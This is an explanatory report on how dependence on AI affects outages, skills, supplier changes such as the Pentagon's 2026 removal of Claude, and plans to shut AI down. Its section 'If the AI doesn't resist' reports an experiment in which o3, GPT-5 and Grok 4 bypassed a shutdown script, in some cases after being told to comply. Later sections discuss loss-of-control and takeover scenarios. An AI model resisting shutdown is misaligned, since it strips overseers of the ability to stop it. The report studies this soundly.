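*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared each five-minute interval of 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during the outages. According to the paper, some of them may have switched to another AI tool, in which case the figure understates the effect of losing all such tools.

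Although there was less trading during the ChatGPT outages, the market worked better in some respects. In He's data, the cost of trading fell slightly (the effective spread, one common measure, narrowed by 4.4%) and volatility fell by 9%. He's explanation is that many small investors get similar answers from ChatGPT and overreact together. Cheng and colleagues, however, conclude that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run, and *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* found signs that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages. These findings may all be right, because a market can be calmer and less well informed at the same time.

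Individual firms may lose more from going without AI than the market does. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) estimates that hedge funds using generative AI earn annual abnormal returns 3 to 5 percentage points higher than those of funds without it, and uses ChatGPT outages as evidence that AI is the cause. But a fund that beats the market does so largely at other investors' expense, so adding up these advantages would greatly exaggerate what the public would lose if every fund lost AI.

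Most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when fewer people used AI and those who did had less practice with it. Nobody seems to have used outages to measure lost software output in the same way, though every GitHub commit has a timestamp. The nearest equivalent is research on Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, such as *Beyond Code* (2025).

### The outages of 3 September 2026

AI services fail often by the standards of older utilities. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time over 90 days, and Anthropic reports 99.4% for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026) describes a count, across four large AI services, of days when a service drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints on the fault-reporting site Downdetector. The count rose from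 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Some of the rise may only reflect growth, since a service with more users will collect more complaints about the same fault.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called this unusual. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. The times below are in US Eastern time and come mainly from *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026).

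| Service | Problems began | Problems ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:26 am | 12:16 pm | "Infrastructure issue", without details |
| Grok | 9:30 am | About 1 pm | Failure at its data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | 10:43 am | 12:55 pm | None |
| Google's Gemini | About 10:45 am, according to users and outside monitors | About 11:15 am | Google confirmed no incident |

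The three companies that confirmed failures named no common cause. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services had reported no major incident at the time, nor had Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic. There is therefore no proof that a shared cloud fault caused all the failures.

There is stronger evidence that Grok's and Claude's problems were linked. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to unnamed companies that use its computers. Anthropic had agreed earlier in the year to rent computing power from SpaceXAI, and Claude's problems began within minutes of Grok's. Neither company has said that the Memphis failure affected Claude.

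ChatGPT failed more than an hour later. Going by uptime figures, ChatGPT is down 0.36% of the time and Claude 0.6%. If their failures were unrelated, both would be down together for roughly 0.002% of the time, or 11 minutes a year. On 3 September they overlapped for 93 minutes. This at best suggests a link, because outages last for hours and even one coincidental overlap would equal several years' expected total. The failures could also be linked without shared machines. Tauschek suggests that users and automatic programs may have moved from the failed services to the ones still working and overloaded them. The order of events fits this explanation, but nobody has shown that it happened.

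If it did happen, it would matter a good deal for dependence, because a rival model could replace the original for a few customers at a time but not for all of them at once. A company can test its backup supplier on a quiet day, find that it works, and still discover during a real outage that thousands of other companies had chosen the same backup.

There are few suppliers, and they depend on some of the same infrastructure companies. ChatGPT accounted for 77% of visits to the 60 largest generative AI tools in April 2025, according to figures cited by He. Amazon's cloud failure in October 2025 disrupted ChatGPT. Tauschek recounts that a faulty update at Google Cloud in June 2025 also stopped several Cloudflare services, because they relied on storage that failed in the same outage. Customers who had bought from both Google and Cloudflare as a precaution were therefore exposed to the same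 failure through both.

Accounts of the September outages list the services that failed but don't measure how much work stopped. In an undated notice, apparently about the same morning, the University of Iowa told staff and students that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini were having problems but that it had seen no direct effect on its users. Programmers probably noticed more. During another Claude outage, many developers found it hard to code efficiently and turned to other tasks, according to Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI*.

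People in most office jobs can spend an hour or two on meetings or reading when AI is unavailable, so a short outage may do little harm even where they use AI for nearly everything. Switching to other work helps less when the outage interrupts an AI agent in the middle of a long task. Tauschek points out that a failed request can then lose several minutes of work and leave a set of changes half finished.

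### How people lose the skill to take over

If an outage lasted for weeks, people would have to do the work themselves, which they could do only if they still knew how. The most discussed evidence that AI erodes such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the exam.

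*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. It compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

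Doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres were busier in the second period, and tired doctors may miss more. Three months seems a short time for an expert to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when they knew the software was off. The distinction matters little to a patient during an outage, but attention would presumably recover faster than a lost skill.

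Programmers who are still learning appear to be at greater risk. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, which everyone took without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant had saved them about two minutes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those who asked it for explanations tended to score higher than those who had it write the code. The experiment covered a single session and did not measure how either group would do after a year in a job.

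Results from longer courses are less alarming. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants. In exams without AI, students who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than the comparison group, a difference well within the margin of error. When they could use AI in the exam, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher, which put the average student ahead of more than three-quarters of the comparison group. On this evidence, learning with AI did not make the students worse programmers, but they performed much better with it than they would in an outage. An employer who judged staff by their everyday work with AI would therefore overestimate how well they could work without it.

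The support workers' improvement with AI is consistent with these results. Their assistant proposed replies that they had to read and could change before sending, so each suggestion gave them an example to learn from. A programmer who hands over a whole task may see only that the finished code works. How much skill people keep probably depends on how much of the work they still do or check themselves, and programming agents now take over more of the work than the assistants in most of these studies did.

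An organisation can also lose its fallback through staff turnover, even if nobody forgets how to work without AI. Suppose everyone on a team can do the job by hand, 8% of them leave each year, and their replacements learn to do it only with AI. After about eight years, half the team can no longer do it unaided. If the team has meanwhile used AI to take on three times as much code, then without AI the other half must each look after six times as much. Each year's change is small, and an outage that lasts only a morning won't reveal the loss.

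Maier and colleagues call for long-term studies of experienced developers who adopt AI, including how much skill they lose. Such studies would need to test participants every few years on work done without AI, and to begin while enough developers still work without AI to form a comparison group.

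## What happened when AI models already in use were withdrawn?

In 2026 the US Department of Defense spent just over seven months removing Claude from its systems, while also using Claude in a war against Iran. Officials ordered the removal, and several people who knew the systems predicted how long it would take, so it is a better test of dependence than a brief outage.

### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

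Anthropic met the Pentagon's security requirements for classified work in late 2024, before any other AI company, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In July 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but the other three companies were slow to reach the classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that Claude was the only model available on those networks in February 2026. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) reported two available models, of which only Claude was among the most advanced at the time.

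Part of the reason was convenience. A defence official told Defense One that Claude was the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said rival companies had also done less to send engineers to work alongside their customers.

Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports. It ran inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that military staff use to analyse intelligence and pick targets. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it was not connected to weapons. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to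 remove Anthropic AI technology* that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in Iran, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. Analysts could presumably have done this work without Claude, but not at that rate.

The Pentagon's leaders seem not to have noticed how much they relied on Claude until January 2026, after American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a hint that the company might cut off access. Michael recalled wondering what would happen if the software failed or refused an instruction during the next operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he took this concern to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, and that it was "a whoa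 moment for the whole leadership".

Winner argues that people who discover they can't do without a system feel bound to keep it running. The Pentagon's leaders made much the same discovery but decided to drop the supplier. Three other companies sold something similar, so the Pentagon had a choice that the critics of technology Winner describes thought they lacked.

Before the break, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to keep Claude on the Pentagon's terms. They also threatened to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. But the two views are compatible, because people can regard a system as dangerous when they depend on it and somebody else controls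 it.

### A deadline that kept moving

Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump told the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk but would continue to serve the Pentagon for "no more than six months" while the military moved to another supplier, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

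The formal notice followed on 5 March and took effect "immediately", according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*, but the military kept using Claude. Even Amodei said it was a priority not to deprive troops of important tools during major combat. A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude from systems including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. It allowed exemptions only for critical work with no viable alternative, and applicants had to submit a plan for limiting the risk.

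Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and the 180 days in the March memo on 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that a second, almost identical memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May, seven weeks later, although the order was less than a page long. Some of the delay therefore came from how slowly a large bureaucracy passes on instructions, and had little to do with how deeply anyone had embedded Claude.

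The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors on 9 July to find every use of Anthropic's products, report by 1 August and finish removing them a month later. Finding every use was difficult because software companies buy parts and services from one another. A contractor might not know that a program it had licensed sent queries to Claude.

Many users did not want to give Claude up. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters, in a story carried by Air Force Times, that they considered it better than its rivals. One official said people were obeying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some staff, however, were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Developers resented losing agents they had made to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to Excel for searches that Claude had done.

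The lawsuits gave agencies and contractors another reason to wait. Anthropic had sued to overturn the designation, and a judge ordered the White House to stop telling agencies to remove the company's products while the case continued, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). One federal agency's chief information officer planned to drag out the removal in the hope of a settlement. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a new supplier or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting in late September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, former officials were still asking the court to reconsider, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*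 (2026).

All this resistance came from people who had to carry out the order, and they could only slow it down. Winner's barrier is supposed to stop the people at the top from giving such an order, but here it did not.

### How long people expected it to take

Forecasts ranged from about three months to 18 months, partly because they covered different jobs. Defense One's estimates came from several people familiar with the dispute. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave his in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who heads the contractor RunSafe Security, gave his to Reuters.

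| Who | Forecast | For what |
|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the dispute, February | Three months or longer | Having an equally powerful model on classified networks again |
| The same group | Twelve months or longer | Replacing what Claude did |
| Hegseth, February | Six months at most | The whole transition |
| Stanley, March | More than a month | Starting the transition |
| Saunders | 12 to 18 months | Certifying a new system in place of an old one |

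Michael said that roughly 90% of the move was complete by 10 September, about six and a half months after Hegseth's announcement (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not specify whether he meant 90% of systems, users, the volume of work or something else. The remaining 10% may well have been the hardest to move.

Hegseth's estimate was a bit optimistic, but closer than the longest ones. This resembles what happened with Russian gas, where the people nearest to the system expected far worse than what followed. But Hegseth, unlike German industry, could make his forecast come true, because he was free to remove Claude whether or not the replacement was as good. An analyst who has gone back to Excel counts as having stopped using Claude, so we can't determine from the date of removal when, or whether, the military recovered everything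 it had lost.

### Minutes to swap, months to settle

The model itself was easy to replace. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", and the magazine said this would take minutes. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement. By early March the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to see which 25 of its "power users" preferred, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting.

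Security approval took much longer. Any replacement must pass strict reviews before it can be used on a classified system, and an older system rebuilt around a new model may need to be certified again. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Approval was hardly faster for unclassified systems. In February a defence official expected more of the leading models to be widely available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, before summer. ChatGPT and Grok did not join Gemini there until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

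Replacing Claude also meant changing the systems built around it. Operators had to change the data they fed into the model, rework how they shared information with intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely, and check that the replacement behaved as expected. Maven contained prompts and workflows that staff had written with Claude Code, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Instructions that produce a useful summary with one model may produce a poor one with another, and the only way to find out is to try them.

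One official gave Vincent a rough idea of how much these surroundings matter. Using Claude at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not run agents or work inside an email inbox, but did not blame the government's models. If the official is right, a model that performs just as well in a test could still be a poor substitute for months, until somebody connects it to the things people need it to read.

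Users also had to adjust. People who have worked with a model for months learn which requests it handles badly and which answers to check twice. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to a machine, worried that it would get worse early in the transition. Staff would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. The problem is easy to miss because nothing stops working, even though slightly more reports are wrong.

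### Had Maven already moved?

Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago". He said the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found Grok far faster than either. One of the contractors who spoke to Reuters had called Claude the best and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both reports could be honest, since the models changed a good deal between spring and autumn, but neither included measurements.

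On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a South Korean news story. This was 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline and six days after the revised one. Several of the BBC's sources said the military had kept using Claude for intelligence work until early October, including in operations against Iran, according to 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a Taiwanese account of the same BBC report. That work involved sorting satellite and drone images and helping to identify targets, which sounds very much like Maven.

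If the sources did mean Maven, Michael's statement was wrong or at least incomplete. His version is possible, but the timing is tight. The Pentagon was still testing replacements in late May, so a move made "months" before 10 September would have had to happen in June or early July. Both sides could be partly right. Palantir may have changed Maven's default model while some older workflows kept using Claude, or the work on Iran may have belonged to the remaining 10% and run on some other system. Michael was responsible for the transition and had reason to describe it as finished. The BBC's sources were anonymous and may each have seen only one part of a large organisation. The public evidence does not justify treating Maven as an example of a quick move.

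One of those sources, a former defence official, told the BBC that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing them once they are integrated would be painful. Michael had similarly said in May that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on a few other models, because connecting anything to classified systems takes so much work.

He concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic. If that model had fallen behind its competitors, he said, troops would have been stuck with it. By May the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight AI developers. The aircraft and weapons maker Lockheed Martin had already taken this approach. It expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models.

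Having several suppliers makes it much easier to drop one, but it doesn't reduce an organisation's overall reliance on language models. It may increase that reliance, because managers who feel safe from any one company's decisions have less reason to keep people who can do the work by hand.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting this data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after making changes that the authority accepted.

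The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as an experiment. For *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they collected hourly records of the work of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. They then compared the change in output in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a fault at GitHub, would cancel out, leaving the effect of the ban.

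The Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people quickly found ways around the ban, and that doing so disrupted their work. The drop is therefore a poor estimate of ChatGPT's value to these programmers, many of whom had probably regained access by the time their output recovered.

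Their revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found less dramatic effects. After the ban, inexperienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, but experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been losing time to errors they could not spot in ChatGPT's suggestions, while experts knew which routine tasks they could safely give it. *Beyond Code*, which studied about 88,000 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%. If so, losing it would reduce output by about 6%, much less than the halving in those first two days.

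ChatGPT was only four months old at the time of the ban. No company had yet organized its work around it, and programmers who lost access could still use Copilot. The ban is good evidence of how fast people look for a way around a restriction, but we can learn little from it about what a similar ban would do today.

### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, expecting people to prefer the new model. Many did not, and they objected so strongly that Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised within about a day to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. He later admitted that it had been a mistake to withdraw models so suddenly when people relied on them in their work.

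In *Please, Don't Kill the Only Model That Still Feels Human*, Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest and found two sorts of dependence. Some people had built GPT-4o into their professional routines, while others had grown attached to it as a companion. The second sort is hard to measure by performance, because a new model may do better on every test and still fail to satisfy someone who misses the old one's manner.

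OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the remaining demand, because most users had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT also has so many users that 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

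The first withdrawal lasted only days, even though OpenAI owned the model, had a replacement ready and needed nobody's permission. The second, technically the same operation, succeeded six months later, when nearly everyone had stopped using the model. OpenAI reversed the first because it was afraid of annoying its customers, a mild reason compared with anything Winner describes.

### Four days with no language model at all

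A diary study from 2026 came closer to testing what happens when people lose every language model at once. Ten people who often used language models in their jobs worked without them for four days. The loss disrupted their routines and exposed gaps in how they carried out tasks. But doing the work themselves also led participants back to professional values they felt they had neglected. They found it hard to stay away from language models because everyone was now expected to use them in everyday work.

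A study of ten people over four days can't show how much output an economy would lose without AI. The participants knew they would soon have the tools back, so they could put off the hardest tasks. Their colleagues and clients still had AI, which could push the result either way. Someone without it may look slow by comparison, but can also get help from a colleague who has it. If a whole office lost AI, expectations would probably fall, but no colleague could offer that help.

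### Changing supplier and doing without

The diary study is the only one of these cases in which people had to give up language models altogether. The Pentagon had ChatGPT and Grok, programmers in Italy had Copilot and ways round the block, and GPT-4o's users had GPT-5. These three cases measure the cost of changing supplier, which can be a small fraction of the cost of doing without. Suppose a model saves an analyst four hours a day and its nearest rival saves three and a half. Once the analyst has got used to the rival, losing the first model costs half an hour a day. Losing both costs four hours, or eight times as much. (The hours are invented, but a senior official did tell Axios before the ban that competing models were "just behind" Claude for specialised government work.)

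The Pentagon case counts against a strong form of the barrier claim, because leaders ordered the removal of a tool they considered vital just before a war. But they allowed six months for the removal, offered exemptions where no alternative existed and kept using Claude in combat until the replacements were in place. The March memo warned that adversaries might exploit weaknesses in Claude, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", according to CBS News, yet it gave commanders 180 days. Presumably officials either did not think the danger was immediate or thought that losing Claude at once would be worse. If they had ordered staff to stop using every supplier's AI at once, staff would have had only Excel and what they remembered of the work.

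## Does dependence defeat safety plans that rely on switching AI off?

A shutdown-based safety argument holds that a dangerous AI system can do only limited damage before people turn it off. Barack Obama made the point casually in a 2016 interview with *Wired*, joking that somebody should stay close to the power cord. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, treats the argument as the natural objection to predictions of an AI catastrophe. A more careful version is to test each new system and shut it down if it proves too capable to be safe. Governments can apply the same reasoning to AI development as a whole, letting it continue for now and restraining it later if they have to.

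For any of these plans to work, people must notice the danger in time, be able to reach every copy of the system that matters, and be willing to shut it down. The system must also be unable to stop them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a similar list and adds that the shutdown must not create a greater hazard than the one it removes. Researchers who write about "the shutdown problem" usually mean the risk that the system will resist. Dependence affects whether people are willing to shut it down, which writers worried about long before computers existed.

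### From Samuel Butler to Bill Joy

In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that has destroyed most of its machines. A treatise called *The Book of the Machines* had persuaded the inhabitants that machines were evolving faster than any living thing had and would become their masters. Its fictional author fears how fast machines are changing, rather than any that already exist, and wants people to check them "while we can still check" them.

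He admits that people can't just give up steam. The population has grown because of it, so withdrawing it suddenly would cause anarchy rather than return the country to its earlier way of life. The effect would be as if the population had doubled overnight with no more food. He makes the breakdown claim a century before Winner and includes a mechanism that Winner does not spell out. People use what they gain from a machine to take on more than they could support without it, like the software team that triples its code because AI can maintain it.

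Unlike the critics in Winner's book, the Erewhonians go ahead anyway and scrap every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they reach by haggling. The civil war over the question is said to have halved the population. The story is fiction, not evidence about real societies, but the treatise's advice to act before dependence deepens has reappeared in serious proposals about AI.

In a BBC talk in May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He said that people would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species, but did not say that switching the machines off would fail. In another talk from about the same time, he expected machines to take control eventually, and referred to *Erewhon*.

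Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, was more worried about time, because people react slowly. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he noted that a driver may see a wall and brake, and still hit it. He argued that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to interfere once it has started, its owners had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

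In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a blunt prediction about dependence to a wide audience in his *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He quoted a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It predicted that people would drift into relying on machines for decisions too complex for humans to make. They would then be unable to turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide". Joy discovered only after reading the passage that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Joy was appalled by the crimes but thought the reasoning deserved an answer.

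Kaczynski, like Winner, had read Jacques Ellul, and the passage is close to Winner's barrier claim and has the same weakness. "Suicide" might describe turning off every machine at once with nothing to replace them, but it poorly describes withdrawing one model and going back to last year's.

### If the AI doesn't resist

Much of the recent debate concerns whether AI would let people switch it off. The standard reason to doubt it is that a system with almost any goal will achieve less of it after a shutdown, and so has a reason to avoid one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and its reason to keep running need not outweigh its other reasons. The argument that AI would resist shutdown also has to cover cases where continuing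 to run would cause a catastrophe, which would itself prevent most goals from being achieved.

He finds the experimental evidence thin as well. In the study he considers the most comprehensive, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the script 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's was still 72%. The most emphatic wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

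Thorstad concludes that much of this resistance came from unclear instructions, and that one low-stakes task can't support predictions about catastrophes. That seems right about this experiment. But all three models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence, in either direction, about the much more capable systems of late 2026.

Even if AI systems always obey a clear request to shut down, somebody still has to make the request. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from safety engineering that treats any organisation as a controller supervising a process, to examine how each part could fail. In one of its scenarios, the people in charge know they should take a system offline but won't, because they depend on it. A company may need the revenue, or a public service may have no other way to operate.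 Politicians or investors may have committed too much money, and managers who have staked their reputations on a project may be slow to admit that anything is wrong.

In another scenario, the system acts faster than its human controllers can respond, which was Wiener's worry. In a third, officials relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong yet, although they may only have been lucky. Barrett and colleagues offer these scenarios as prompts for engineers and don't estimate how likely each one is. Better evidence for unwillingness comes from outside AI, such as Germany's refusal to give up Russian gas in 2022.

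Removing an AI's resistance to shutdown could even make dependence on it more dangerous. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, explores giving an AI the main goal of being shut down, with a switch that only a system with dangerous abilities could reach. A weaker system would do useful work instead. Conitzer sees a problem if this works well for years and society comes to rely on the AI, which then manages to reach the switch. The safety device would then cause the breakdown that Winner feared, without any human decision.

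### Four kinds of stop

"Switching AI off" can mean several things, and they differ enormously in cost.

| Kind of stop | What people lose | What can replace it | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting new training | Better models in future | The models already running | Anthropic's pause of some training |
| Withdrawing one model | Its particular abilities and manner | An older or rival model | OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
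| Stopping one provider | All of that company's models | Rivals, if they have the capacity | The Pentagon's removal of Claude |
| Stopping all inference | Every model in use | Older software, people, doing without | None |

Halting new training disrupts users the least. Axios reported on 1 September 2026 that Anthropic had paused some of its training. The company's existing models remained in use, so the pause did not interrupt anyone's work as an outage would.

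*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) relies on this difference. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide they must. In the plan he considers, countries would ban training runs above a certain size, gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Existing models would keep running, partly because this makes the plan easier to accept politically. Training is also much easier to detect than running a model, because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

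Barnett still counts dependence among the ways governments could lose the option. He rates both dependence and the spread of untracked chips as "difficult" to reverse, but he worries more about progress in training methods, which he rates "almost impossible" to reverse. In his analysis, dependence and the political influence of AI companies make each other worse. Even a halt to training would disappoint investors who had paid for data centres on the assumption that models would keep improving, and patients who hoped for better medicine. It should meet less resistance than a halt to inference, because people would lose something they expected rather than something they already used. But the resistance would probably increase each year as the investments grew.

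A halt to training could also take away the models people already use, however. If rival countries don't trust the equipment meant to distinguish training from inference, they may have to power down their chips and let each other's inspectors check that they are off. The same could happen if somebody had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, because governments would have to control where it ran. Deleting the model would not reassure other countries, because nobody knows how to prove that no copy survives. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

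So Barnett's plan works best if the models already in use are safe to leave running, as he assumes they are. His definition of a dangerous model includes one that can substantially help develop a directly harmful successor. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. This doesn't show that Claude meets the definition, since writing code is only part of AI research, but the assumption looks less secure than it would have a few years ago.

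The obvious response to a fault in a new model is to go back to an older one. Conitzer thinks this might work if the damage from losing the new model isn't too immediate. The company must have kept the older model working, and customers must have kept the prompts and software they used with it. The older model must also lack the fault, which is likely if the fault came from a recent change but less likely if it came from the way the company trains all its models.

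Changing provider raises a similar problem. The Pentagon could give up Claude because it had ChatGPT and Grok. Switching works when the trouble is with one company, such as a contract dispute or a security flaw. If the danger comes from something all advanced models have in common, the replacement is dangerous too. Removing that danger would take a broader shutdown, which would leave fewer substitutes. Dependence is therefore a fairly weak objection to shutting down one faulty product, but a much stronger objection to shutting down advanced AI in general.

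No country has tried to stop all AI models from running, and a few companies could not do it together, because thousands of people have downloaded openly available models and can run them on their own machines. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) warn in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that if AI becomes part of power grids, communication networks and the financial system, unplugging it might disrupt civilisation. Few services depend on AI that heavily now.

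Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that no kind of stop undoes what people and other programs have already done with a model's output. If a hospital's AI has been recommending the wrong dose for a month, turning it off protects future patients, but somebody still has to find the patients it already affected.

### How much evidence a stop needs

Suppose an AI system has a probability $p$ of causing harm of size $H$ unless somebody stops it, and that stopping it costs $C$. To begin with, assume that the stop would work completely. A person who compares expected losses should order it when

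$$pH>C.$$

The probability therefore has to exceed a threshold of

$$p^*=\frac{C}{H}.$$

Dependence raises $C$, the loss from stopping the system. Suppose $H$ is 1,000, measured in the same unit as $C$. If $C is 10, the threshold is 1%. If society comes to rely on the system and $C$ rises to 200, the threshold rises to 20%. An estimated 5% chance of disaster would justify a shutdown in the first case but not in the second, although the AI is equally dangerous in both.

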